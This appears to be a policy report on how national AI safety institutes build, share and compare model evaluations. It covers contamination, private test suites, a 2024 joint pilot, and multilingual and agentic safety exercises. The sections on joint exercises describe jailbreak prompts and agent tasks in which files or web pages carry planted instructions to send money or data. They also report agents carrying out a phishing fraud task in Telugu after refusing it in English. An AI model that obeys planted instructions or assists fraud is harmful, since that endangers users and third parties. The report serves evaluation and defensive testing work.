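A saturated test is still useful for checking that testers have set up an evaluation correctly. If a model that normally scores 95% scores 70%, the testers have probably made a mistake. CAISI reran GPQA Diamond on GLM-5.2 for this purpose and checked that its result matched the developer's. But a regulator needs harder tasks to find out whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one.

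### Contamination

A suite is contaminated when its answers are in a model's training data, which lets the model score well from memory. CAISI distinguishes this from cases where an agent finds the answer during the test. Testers can largely prevent those cases by cutting off internet access, but no sandbox helps once the model has learned the answers.

SWE-Bench Verified is a likely case of contamination. It tests whether models can repair real faults in 12 public code libraries, and the actual repairs have been online for years. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, tests whether models can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench. Contamination would produce this pattern, since a weaker model that has memorized the repairs can score nearly as well as a stronger one that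 works them out.

The pattern isn't proof, because the two tests measure different skills and CTF-Archive, which is public, separates the same two models by more than PortBench does. The pattern also doesn't divide neatly by country. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on the public software test but trails it by 17 points on the private one. SWE-Bench Verified is also losing value for the other reason, since the best model in the July assessment scored almost 90%.

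The choice of tests can change a government's view of a model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro appeared about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's suite, which includes private tests and which CAISI fixed before seeing the results, the model lagged by about eight months. Contamination may explain some of the difference, and DeepSeek may also have picked tests its model did well on. Either way, a regulator without its own private tests would have had trouble noticing the larger lag.

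### Publishing a suite or keeping it private

If an institute publishes a suite, every state can use it, check it for faults and compare results, but developers can also train on it, deliberately or by accident. Keeping the suite private keeps the answers out of training data for longer, but states without access cannot run or examine the tests and have to trust the results the owner reports.

Keeping a task suite private doesn't prevent saturation, because a model that improves enough will pass a test it has never seen. The best score on PortBench has already reached 80%. A government that keeps a suite private may therefore exclude its partners and still have to replace the suite soon.

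Outsiders also can't assume that the owner of private tests will share them. NIST says the American center's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A small state that wants the center's private tests to enforce its own rules on American companies would be asking for help with enforcement that the center may have instructions to oppose.

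One compromise is to publish some tasks and hold back others of the same kind, as CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests. Other states get working examples, and the owner gets a test for contamination, which the comparison of SWE-Bench with PortBench could not provide. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 public tasks and 60 of 100 equally hard hidden ones. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap. A 10-point gap would be weak evidence of contamination, and smaller suites can reliably detect only larger gaps.

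Hidden tasks do not stay hidden forever. To test a commercial model, an institute normally has to send the questions to the company's servers and rely on the company not to keep them or train on them. CAISI runs open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 on servers it controls, so it does not have to send the questions to the company.

Another remedy is to keep producing new tasks. Mathematics contests supply some every year at no cost to the institute, and software can make variants of old tasks by changing names and numbers. New tasks deal with contamination for a while, but they also have to be harder than the old ones. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, a 2026 appeal on behalf of capture-the-flag competitions, reports that GPT-5.5 and later models can solve a medium-hard challenge from a single request, and that human authors cannot write harder ones fast enough.

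Changing the tasks also makes it harder to compare this year's model with last year's. CAISI's rating formula can help if a few models are tested on both the old and the new tasks, because testers can then estimate the difficulty of both sets on one scale. Somebody has to pay for those extra runs, and every state that writes its own tasks needs some overlap with the others.

Organisations can also share the use of a suite without sharing its contents. NIST launched a programme of this kind in July 2026, Bennet (2026) reported in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. According to Executive Gov, a news site about the American government, an organisation contributes a dataset and a task that other participants cannot see. Developers submit models, and the contributor learns how the best ones performed.

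In the same way, Kenya could contribute dangerous requests in Swahili and learn which models refuse them, without showing the requests to other governments. It would have to trust the organiser with the data, and it would get no result for a model whose developer didn't take part. It could try better prompts or read the transcripts only if the organiser allowed it. The arrangement suits routine comparisons better than an investigation of one suspicious model.

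Governments with closer ties can also use private benchmarks in joint tests. According to NIST, the American and British institutes used both public and private benchmarks when they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3's cyber abilities in 2026. Such cooperation depends on rules for sharing sensitive material between governments, and so far it helps the states that already have the most resources.

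### Who should build which suites

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four ways to get a suite built. An institute can write it alone, write it with hired experts, fund an outside group to write it, or leave the work to AI companies. Companies have the expertise and the models, but they have an interest in tests that make their products look safe. Outside groups that depend on companies for income may have the same interest, though a weaker one.

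A proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has two steps. A government first asks who has the expertise, money, security clearance and access to models needed to build the test. From that group, it then prefers whoever can work quickly and independently. If the best-placed builder has a conflict of interest, the government should ask itself whether it would notice a bad test.

Who should build a test depends on the risk. Building a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may require classified information and deep access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues recommend leaving this to institutes and related public bodies. For tests of whether a model helps a novice with information that is already public, they recommend funding several outside groups and perhaps requiring companies to build tests that others can verify. They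 recommend the same for tests of misuse in cyberattacks, because much of the expertise lies outside government and little of the necessary information is secret.

They also suggest that institutes specialise. Those in countries with leading developers could build the tests that need deep access, and might run the most critical ones for other institutes. Small states could then spend their money on tests that nobody else will write for them, such as those in their own languages or for compliance with their own laws. This division of labour makes financial sense, but it leaves small states dependent on their partners for evidence about the gravest risks.

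Deciding who builds a suite is separate from deciding who may see it. Some cybersecurity tasks are public, such as those in CTF-Archive. But CAISI has a private set of 30 requests for help with attacks, and *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a private suite of capture-the-flag tasks at the British institute. CAISI also keeps its sensitive biology questions private. A well-chosen biology question can point to a step that matters for a weapon, and a detailed answer key could serve as instructions.

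If a suite is private only to keep the answers out of training data, as PortBench is, its owner can publish it once it has worn out. By then it is a poor test of new models, but other institutes can still learn from how it works. A suite of dangerous biological questions remains hazardous even after every model can answer them correctly, so its owner can never publish it.

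## Why the same test gave different results in different countries

Pooling saves money only if a test result means the same thing in every country. Before Kenya relies on a British score, it needs to know that its own staff would have got a similar one. The Network looked into this in its first joint exercise, in October and November 2024. Three institutes gave the same model the same tests, and their scores on one test differed by more than nine points.

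### The pilot of 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. They used public tests that they thought were probably saturated, because learning to run tests together mattered more to them than the scores. Their experts met every week and wrote down the settings they chose. The scores, in per cent, come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Singapore gave no margins of error.

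| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), at first | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| GSM8K, after joint debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

GSM8K consists of word problems with numerical answers. All three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart.

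The institutes had to extract the model's numerical answer from each reply before comparing it with the right answer. This step, called parsing, easily goes wrong. Suppose the right answer is 18 and the model ends with "The shop makes 18 dollars from the last 9 cakes." A program that takes the last number in the reply records 9 and marks a correct answer wrong. Testers also cap the length of a reply, and step-by-step reasoning takes up a lot of text. If the cap is too low, the reply breaks off before the model reaches its answer, and the program either finds nothing to mark or picks up a number from the middle of the calculation.

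The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to parsing and the caps. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On GSM8K's standard set of 1,319 problems, that is about 83 more correct answers from the same model. The institutes did not publish how much each fault contributed.

A score of 89.9% looks plausible. Singapore had two other results to compare it with, but a regulator testing alone might well have concluded that the model was worse at arithmetic than it was.

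The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one. If the published margins are standard errors, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. Chance is an even less likely explanation because both institutes used the same problems. The British institute apparently chose different solved examples, which may have lowered the score slightly.

SQuAD 2.0 gives the model a passage and a question about it. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, which shows whether the model will make one up. The institutes scored the replies with F1, which combines precision (how much of the reply belongs to the expected answer) and recall (how much of the expected answer is in the reply):

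F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the expected answer is "1648" and the model replies "It was signed in 1648", only one of its five words matches. Precision is 0.2, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.33, so a correct reply gets a third of the marks. A tester who tells the model to answer in as few words as possible can raise its score without improving its understanding of the passage.

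The institutes deliberately used different prompts to see how much the wording affected scores. Britain gave basic instructions and no examples. Singapore also gave basic instructions but added four examples, which show a model what a good reply looks like. The American institute had the model reason step by step, gave it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. The scores rose in that order, but several things changed at once, so the pilot cannot show how much each one contributed.

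The SQuAD scores differed even though nobody had made a mistake. A law that applied only to models scoring above 80 on this test would cover Llama under the American result but not under the other two. The institutes' solution was to report the range of scores across different ways of prompting. A regulator can learn more from knowing that the model scored between 73 and 83 depending on the prompt than from any one of the three scores.

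Only the American institute ran the last test, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers gave it worked examples in English for every question, even when the question was in another language. Using the same examples throughout may have caused some of the gap and made the scores less comparable. The members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer, for instance by providing examples in each language.

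The institutes ran the pilot with both Inspect and Moonshot, but they didn't publish a comparison in which only the framework changed. The pilot therefore doesn't show how much the choice of framework alone affects the results.

The institutes also warned about differences in the model itself, such as quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and 405 at one byte. An institute with few chips may have to test the one-byte version, which can score differently, so two countries can publish results under the same model name after testing slightly different models.

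### The rules the members agreed on

The members' first common rules came out of their San Diego meeting in December 2025 and were published in February 2026 as eight areas of consensus, which the AI Security Institute summarised. Evaluators should state a test's purpose before running it and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly. Even with little money, they should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts. The other areas concern separate reporting of each evaluation, headline findings that non-specialists can understand, validity (including estimates of uncertainty), and differences between languages and cultures.

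These rules would require anyone comparing the British result of 73.3 with the American 82.7 to explain that the testers had put different amounts of work into their prompts. However, the members did not agree on how flexible report templates should be or how much information evaluators should share. Both matter for comparing results, because a country can only check the settings its partner reports.

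In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed guidance for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. Under this guidance, scoring should always use identical criteria and graders, but the prompts and settings used to obtain answers may vary if the purpose of the test requires it. For example, testers comparing how well two models cope with a particular prompt should give both exactly that prompt, while testers measuring what each model is capable of should look for the prompt that suits it best.

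By this standard, the first GSM8K results were not comparable, because the institutes in effect marked the same kind of answer by different rules. The SQuAD results are all valid, but they measure different things. A regulator worried about what a determined attacker could get out of a model should look at results from testers who worked hard on their prompts. A regulator that wants to know what ordinary users will experience may learn more from tests that used basic instructions.

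When testers can adjust prompts, they need separate tasks for tuning and final scoring, because luck alone can inflate a result. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 75% with every prompt. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will be about 83%. On new tasks, that prompt would score about 75%. Such luck would add less than a point on SQuAD, where the margins of error were below half a point, so it can't explain the American lead. But suites of agent tasks are much smaller, so luck can inflate their scores more.

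Holding tasks back also makes the final score less precise. If an institute held back 20% of the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive, it would have 57 for the final run. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error would be 6.6 points, compared with 3 for the whole suite. The members say that the number of tasks matters more than the percentage held back.

Two institutes that want to compare final scores also need to hold back the same tasks for final testing. Otherwise, if they share prompts, one may have tuned its prompts on the other's final tasks. When a benchmark has no ready-made split between tuning and final tasks, the guidance tells evaluators to make their own and document it. The documentation lets a partner see how the splits differ but doesn't remove the difference.

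The guidance also recommends version numbers such as 1.0.0 for the code of each evaluation. The first number changes with the design of the test, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. The third number matters too, because Singapore's correction on GSM8K was a bug fix and moved the score by more than six points.

Evaluators should keep full logs for the judge model as well as the model under test. With the logs, they should record the exact model, the company that hosted it, all the settings, and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the code. They should also label each run as a trial or the final test. A partner could then look for a parsing error without a series of weekly meetings.

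The guidance's check for badly hosted models is weaker. Companies that host the same model can run it with different limits or a faulty set-up, so the members suggest comparing first results with scores published by the developer or others. They would use the exploratory tasks, but they recommend running only two to five. With the set-up that produced 89.9% on GSM8K, Singapore would have had a 59% chance of getting five out of five right. A check this small can expose a model that barely works, but it will often miss a fault the size of Singapore's.

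A model can give different answers even when the settings are the same. Testers can set its "temperature" to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely continuation, but results still vary slightly, partly because of how the provider groups requests. This variation is another reason to repeat each task, which the members recommend where the budget allows.

Researchers at Princeton University want repeating tests to be a basic requirement. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which they repeated each task five times. The same agent often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next under identical conditions. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail.

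Two agents could both average 70% on a test of 100 tasks, but one might always solve the same 70 while the other has a 70% chance on every task. Any two institutes that test the first agent will get the same score. If they each run the second agent once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 6.5 points, so they could easily mistake chance for a fault in each other's set-up. If they each run every task five times, the standard error falls to 2.9 points.

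The Princeton researchers were responding to the American draft on which much of the Network's guidance builds. CAISI published this draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network published its areas of consensus. It is voluntary guidance for automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance follows the first two parts and often refers readers to the draft for details, but it has no section corresponding to the third.

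The American government sees the Network as a way to spread its own practices. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts and that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in the Network. This hardly matters for a rule like keeping tuning tasks separate, which is sound no matter who proposes it. Other countries have more reason to be careful when the members discuss what to measure or publish.

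### Tests outside the guidance

The guidance covers existing automated tests, mainly tests of what a model can do, such as GSM8K and SQuAD. Most of what a regulator would want to know about dangerous models falls outside its scope.

Agent tests such as capture-the-flag challenges are outside its scope. The members say that many of their practices also apply to agents, but that agents raise further questions about reliability, the software that runs them and the configuration of the sandbox. They refer readers to NIST AI 800-2, METR and others for these questions. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint exercise on agents that the members had already run in 2025.

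Agent tests have more settings that can differ, and researchers often leave them out of their reports. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) scored how fully well-known papers described their tests. Eight papers on agents averaged 0.38 out of 1, while four on simpler question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the model, and none fully specified the container the agent worked in. When two such papers report different results for the same model, readers often can't find out why. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the exact figures are uncertain.

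Even with better reporting, two institutes that run a flawed benchmark in the same way will agree on a misleading score. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) draws on audits that found frequent flaws in widely used agent benchmarks, such as incomplete checks of whether the agent had succeeded and testing software that the agent could exploit.

The guidance also omits safeguard tests, in which testers try to get a model to do things it should refuse, and human uplift studies. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task, for example by comparing people who use it with people who have only an internet search. These studies give the most direct evidence of whether a model could help an unskilled attacker, because they measure what people achieve with it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift studies,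 which was published on 24 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for superintelligence, the term President Trump ordered federal agencies to use in place of AI, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

The guidance doesn't cover how to build new tests. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so two countries that follow it may get the same score and still disagree about whether it is dangerously high.

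For small states, the most awkward gap in the guidance concerns money. The Network acknowledges that evaluators with tight budgets have to choose among its recommendations, but it leaves open which ones to put first and whether a version of a test that uses less computing counts as good practice. A small institute that can afford only the cheaper version therefore can't cite the guidance to show that its result is comparable with a British one.

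### What common software can settle

Common software can remove unintended differences between results. If all three institutes had used the same version of GSM8K, parser and length limit, Singapore's first score would probably have matched the American one. A framework can also record settings automatically, which would fill many of the gaps that Ghaderi found.

But if the shared parser had been faulty, all three institutes would have got the same wrong score and had no reason to look for an error. Singapore's mistake was discovered because the teams had not all done the same thing. Institutes that standardise on one framework therefore still need someone to write an important test independently now and then, or at least to read the transcripts.

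No framework could have settled the disagreement over SQuAD, because Inspect will run either the British prompt or the American one. The staff have to decide whether to measure ordinary use or the most the model can do, how long to spend on prompts, which tasks to hold back, and which judge model to trust. They have to agree before anyone sees a score, because afterwards each team will be tempted to defend the method that gave its own result. After the pilot, the institutes discussed doing this through pre-registration, in which researchers fix their plan before they collect any data.

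Agreement takes staff time. In the pilot, experts from three countries met weekly for about two months, for three public tests of a model that anyone could download. Much of this work won't need repeating, since the institutes can reuse the plan for later models. But for each new model, they will still have to agree on when to stop tuning the prompts.

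## How the institutes divided the work in joint tests

In the 2024 pilot, three institutes ran the same tests side by side. This exposed Singapore's parsing error, but it also meant doing the same work three times. In the next two exercises, one or a few institutes ran each test for all the members, and the others supplied languages, tasks and people to read the results.

### The second exercise: one test in ten languages

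Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise. The members wanted a common way to test safeguards in different languages, and to learn how far they could trust a judge model to do the marking. They presented first results in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2025, describes the language tests in full.

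The institutes chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google. They took 699 English prompts from three public collections, covering privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. They translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, often by correcting a machine translation. For some languages they translated only part of the set, but they still produced more than 6,000 new prompts.

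Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, and a third model judged the replies. Each institute then marked replies by hand in one to three languages, following a guide that Singapore had written. Australia and Japan also repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

On average, the human markers accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's. The members did not reveal which model was which. Replies were usually a little less safe in other languages than in English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Jailbreaks worked best. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

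The judge model was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. Its most common error was accepting replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair. The tested model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge passed the reply because of the warning, but the human marker failed it because the details would help the user go ahead.

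Errors of this size could undermine the comparison the members set out to make. The gap between English and the other languages was at most about 15%, and in Japanese the judge disagreed with the human markers more often than that. If the judge's errors were mostly too lenient, a test without human markers could have missed the gap entirely.

The human markers also had difficulties. Canada's team translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the replies by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016. A shared prompt about copyright can therefore test for misuse in one country but not in another. Most languages had few markers, and the published results come from a single run in each language.

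The members divided the labour further in the exercise's smaller cybersecurity strand. France contributed an internal benchmark of 13,000 prompts, Japan and South Korea translated test material, and Britain ran all the tests on Mistral Large using Inspect. Britain ran each prompt in the French benchmark ten times, for 130,000 samples, and each of the 40 Cybench challenges ten times in each of two languages, for another 800.

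Other members, including the United States, then helped analyse the results. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), agreeing on prompts at the start and using Inspect throughout made the review faster than in the pilot. The members did not say how much time they saved, and their February account contains no scores from this strand.

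### The third exercise: fraud and leaked data

In the third exercise, the members tested agents. They published the results for their July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report came later. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists about 70 contributors from nine of the Network's ten members, all but the United States. The United States had not left the Network, since NIST reports that the American center hosted the members in December 2025.

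Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It covered English and eight other languages; Hindi was added, and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. Each language had 156 tasks and 132 tools, such as an email program or a bank account. The tools were simulated, so an agent could not steal real money. Translation took more work than before because the members also had to translate parts of the tools' code. They produced about 1,200 translated tasks and 1,000 translated tools.

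The tasks came in three kinds, and an agent had to behave differently in each to pass. When the user asked for something harmful, such as a forged identity, the agent had to refuse. When the request was harmless but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to send money or data to a stranger, the agent had to ignore the instruction. In the remaining tasks nobody meant any harm, but a careless agent could cause some. For example, if a user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file and one of them contained a password, the agent had to leave out the password or ask what to do.

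Singapore ran all the main tests on Moonshot, with a larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one as the agents and two more models as judges. The other institutes translated the material and marked the agents' transcripts by hand in their own languages. France and Kenya also contributed tasks, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's marking of the English results.

Averaged across languages, the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one about 23%. Their best results in any one language were about 57% and 35%. These rates are far below those of the second exercise, which suggests that models are less safe as agents than in conversation, although the two exercises tested different models and risks.

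However, the overall pass rate is a poor guide to safety. According to Kenya's breakdown, 93 of the 156 tasks came from malicious users. An agent that refused every request would pass all 93 and fail the other 63, scoring 60%. It would be useless but would still beat the best average the report gives for any language. France's team concluded that testers should report each kind of task separately.

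Agents could also appear safe because they lacked ability. In Farsi, they often began harmful tasks but failed to finish them because they could not operate the translated tools. Canada's team expected agents to become more dangerous in Farsi as their grasp of the language improves. In Telugu, some agents changed people's names back into Latin letters, which did not match the Telugu spelling the tools required, so the task failed.

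### How far the markers agreed

Judge models did worse at marking agents than they had at marking conversations. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the averages at about 23% and 28%. In a typical disagreement, an agent started on a malicious request and then stopped to ask the user a question. The human markers failed it for going along with part of the request, while some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete.

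The real range may be wider. In Singapore's own results for Hindi, the second judge's disagreement rate was 44% for fraud and 52% for leaks, so the combined rate must be above the supposed maximum of 41%. The teams may have treated unclear cases differently, because the main figures leave out every transcript that the human marker labelled "not applicable".

In Japan's comparison, one automated judge was more lenient than human markers on some tasks and stricter on others. It passed the smaller model on 72% of the harmless English tasks, compared with 28% for the human markers. On English tasks with planted instructions, it passed the larger model on 26%, compared with 66% for the human markers. A regulator that relied on this judge would have thought the smaller model much safer than it was and the larger one much less safe. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation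 and Science has since advised evaluators to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. Given these results, that sample would have to include every language and every kind of task.

The human markers didn't always agree either. Japan reported that the smaller model passed seven of the 25 harmless tasks in English (28%), while Australia reported three (12%). Australia blamed its low figure mainly on tool failures. Seah and colleagues note that some markers forced such cases into pass or fail, while others preferred "not applicable". Markers could also disagree about whether an action was harmful, for instance when an agent sent a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

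South Korea compared the marks for identical tasks in English and Korean. Of 112 transcripts that passed in English, 50 failed in Korean, while only 9 that failed in English passed in Korean. Random error is unlikely to explain this imbalance, but it could reflect stricter marking in Korean as well as weaker safeguards.

France and South Korea used the shared material to run their own experiments without having to build a test first. France tried a different agent model and simpler instructions for the judge. The original instructions had the judge identify the type of task before marking it, although the testers already knew the type. South Korea varied the temperature setting and found no significant effect on safety. It also compared larger and smaller versions of the same models, and the larger ones generally passed more tasks.

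### Kenya's part

Kenya, the member with the most in common with the small states discussed here, wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, translated the whole collection into Kiswahili and marked the results. It also helped to analyse the cybersecurity strand, but it did not run any of the tests.

Kenya's fraud tasks drew on Kenyan life. In one, based on a fraud that Kenyans know well, the agent had to pose as a customer service worker at Safaricom, the telephone company behind the mobile payment service M-Pesa, and get a customer to change their PIN through a fake link. Both agents refused the task in English but carried it out when Canada's team tried it in Telugu, a weakness that neither Kenya nor Canada would have been likely to find alone. Singapore adapted the Kenyan tasks for Hindi by substituting the Indian company Airtel.

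In Kiswahili, the larger model passed 51% of the tasks and the smaller one 20%. They differed most on 13 fraud tasks with planted instructions, where the larger model passed all of them and the smaller one none. The smaller model switched to English in about a quarter of its answers. The judges disagreed with Kenya's markers in 38% and 42% of cases, and Kenya recommended investing in human markers who are fluent in Kiswahili.

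To get this evidence, Kenya needed people who could translate and read transcripts, but it did not need a computing platform or experience of running agents. It would have had to provide the Kiswahili speakers anyway, because no other member was going to.

### The third exercise: cybersecurity

Britain led the other strand, on capture-the-flag challenges. Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the tests on Inspect. They used the 40 Cybench challenges, in the version published by the American center, and 79 mostly easier ones from a benchmark called InterCode. The United States took no part, but the exercise depended partly on its code.

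The three institutes first ran a common baseline with two open-weight models, known only as Model E and Model F. The models had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings, such as the temperature, the prompt or the tools. Kenya, Canada and South Korea joined for the analysis, which they could do from the logs without running a model.

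The members mainly wanted to know which settings change an agent's score, so they used HiBayES, a statistical method from the British institute. Ten attempts at each of 79 challenges give 790 results, but the results are not independent, because a model that solves a challenge once will often solve it again. Suppose a model always solves half the challenges and never solves the rest. As an estimate of how it would do on similar challenges, its 50% score has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, the same as with 79 independent results. Treating all 790 results as independent would give a standard error of 1.8 points.

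HiBayES avoids this mistake by giving each challenge its own difficulty and grouping the challenges by benchmark. In simplified form, the version that best fitted the data was

p = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where

x = benchmark + challenge + model + tokens + tools + prompt + temperature + (model × temperature).

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and each term raises or lowers it. The last term lets temperature affect the two models differently. The analysts assumed at the start that each setting probably had little effect, so only a clear pattern in the data could produce a large estimate.

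The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success rates. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on InterCode but only 10.5% on Cybench, and Model F in 56.5% and 8.2%. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect. Without the Python tool, for example, agents ran Python from the command line instead, though Model E then used 13 times as many tokens on InterCode.

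The report's detailed analysis shows that Model E's success rate fell as the temperature rose, while Model F's hardly changed. The list of findings at the end of the report swaps the two models, and UK AISI repeated the error in its summary. The results may have differed because Model F could choose only among the 64 most likely tokens at each step, which limits how erratic a high temperature can make a model, while Model E had no such restriction.

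To find out how much computing an agent needs, the analysts recorded how many tokens each completed attempt used. They then calculated how many attempts would still have succeeded under lower token limits, without rerunning the models. Both models gained little beyond one million tokens, and doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no further successes.

Model E usually failed on Cybench because it repeated itself rather than because of the token limit, although it ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts. In 55% of its attempts, the analysts found consecutive steps with nearly identical reasoning. Model F tended to give up instead, which used fewer tokens.

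These limits would be a bad guide for testing current models. Both models failed about nine in ten attempts on Cybench, and a weak agent gains little from extra time. The British institute's 2026 finding that higher limits change agents' measured ability is more relevant to an institute planning a test now.

The uncertainty in the scores shrank over the first five attempts at each challenge and then levelled off. An institute with little money could therefore have stopped at five, halving the number of runs. A single attempt would have been unreliable, because Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode challenges on some attempts but not others, and Model E had similarly mixed results on 39. The report suggests that future exercises also count how many challenges a model solves at least once in, say, ten attempts. That measure suits threats like hacking, where an attacker can keep trying and needs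 to succeed only once.

Some of the models' failures were the testers' fault. A keyword search of the InterCode transcripts found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one challenge, the agents had to download a publicly available file, but the sandbox could not reach the website, and both models failed all ten attempts. In another, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four failures out of ten.

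These percentages don't show how many attempts failed because of the faults, since an agent can sometimes work around a fault and a keyword search will flag some harmless messages. But if every affected attempt had succeeded, Model F's success rate on InterCode would have risen from about 57% to 74%, and Model E's from about 68% to 72%. The faults could therefore explain some or all of Model E's lead.

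A separate scan by a language model flagged failed internet connections in almost all of the roughly 40 challenges the agents usually failed, and in very few of those they usually solved. Some of the "hard" challenges may have needed a connection the agents did not have. Matching scores from three institutes could not have revealed this, just as they could not have revealed a fault in a shared parser. The members found the faults by examining transcripts.

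### Singapore and South Korea build the same test twice

The AI Security Institute's account of the Network's July 2026 meeting, where members worked on written guidance instead, does not mention a fourth exercise. Two members, Singapore and South Korea, have continued joint testing on a smaller scale. They tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, such as welcoming a new employee or processing a refund. They agreed on the scenarios and marking criteria, but each built its own testing system to see how much the system affected the result.

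How the institutes divided the work affected the results a great deal. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the first round, in which each institute ran three models ten times through 11 scenarios. The best model did everything correctly and safely in 39% of Singapore's runs and 8% of South Korea's. Singapore attributed the gap to differences in the set-up and in the software around the agent. Both institutes still ranked the three models in the same order.

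They published a refined version in June 2026, with six scenarios from each country. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three models on each country's scenarios, which makes six comparisons. The percentages are the share of runs in which the agent met every correctness and safety criterion.

| Scenarios from | Model | Run by Singapore | Run by South Korea |
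|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| Singapore | B | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| Singapore | C | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| South Korea | A | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| South Korea | B | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| South Korea | C | 19.2 | 18.3 |

The two results are within five points of each other in five of the six pairs, but differ by 23 points in the sixth. The institutes also disagreed about which model was the most capable. Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's runs, while Model A met the most overall in South Korea's.

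South Korea built its system on Inspect, while Singapore used its own software. Their setups also differed in other ways, so the choice of framework may not explain the differences in their results. In both setups, a second model played the user. South Korea's agent had to call a tool to speak to it, while Singapore's system alternated between the two automatically. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and South Korea after 150 messages, and one step can contain several messages. Singapore also left unfinished runs out of its percentages.

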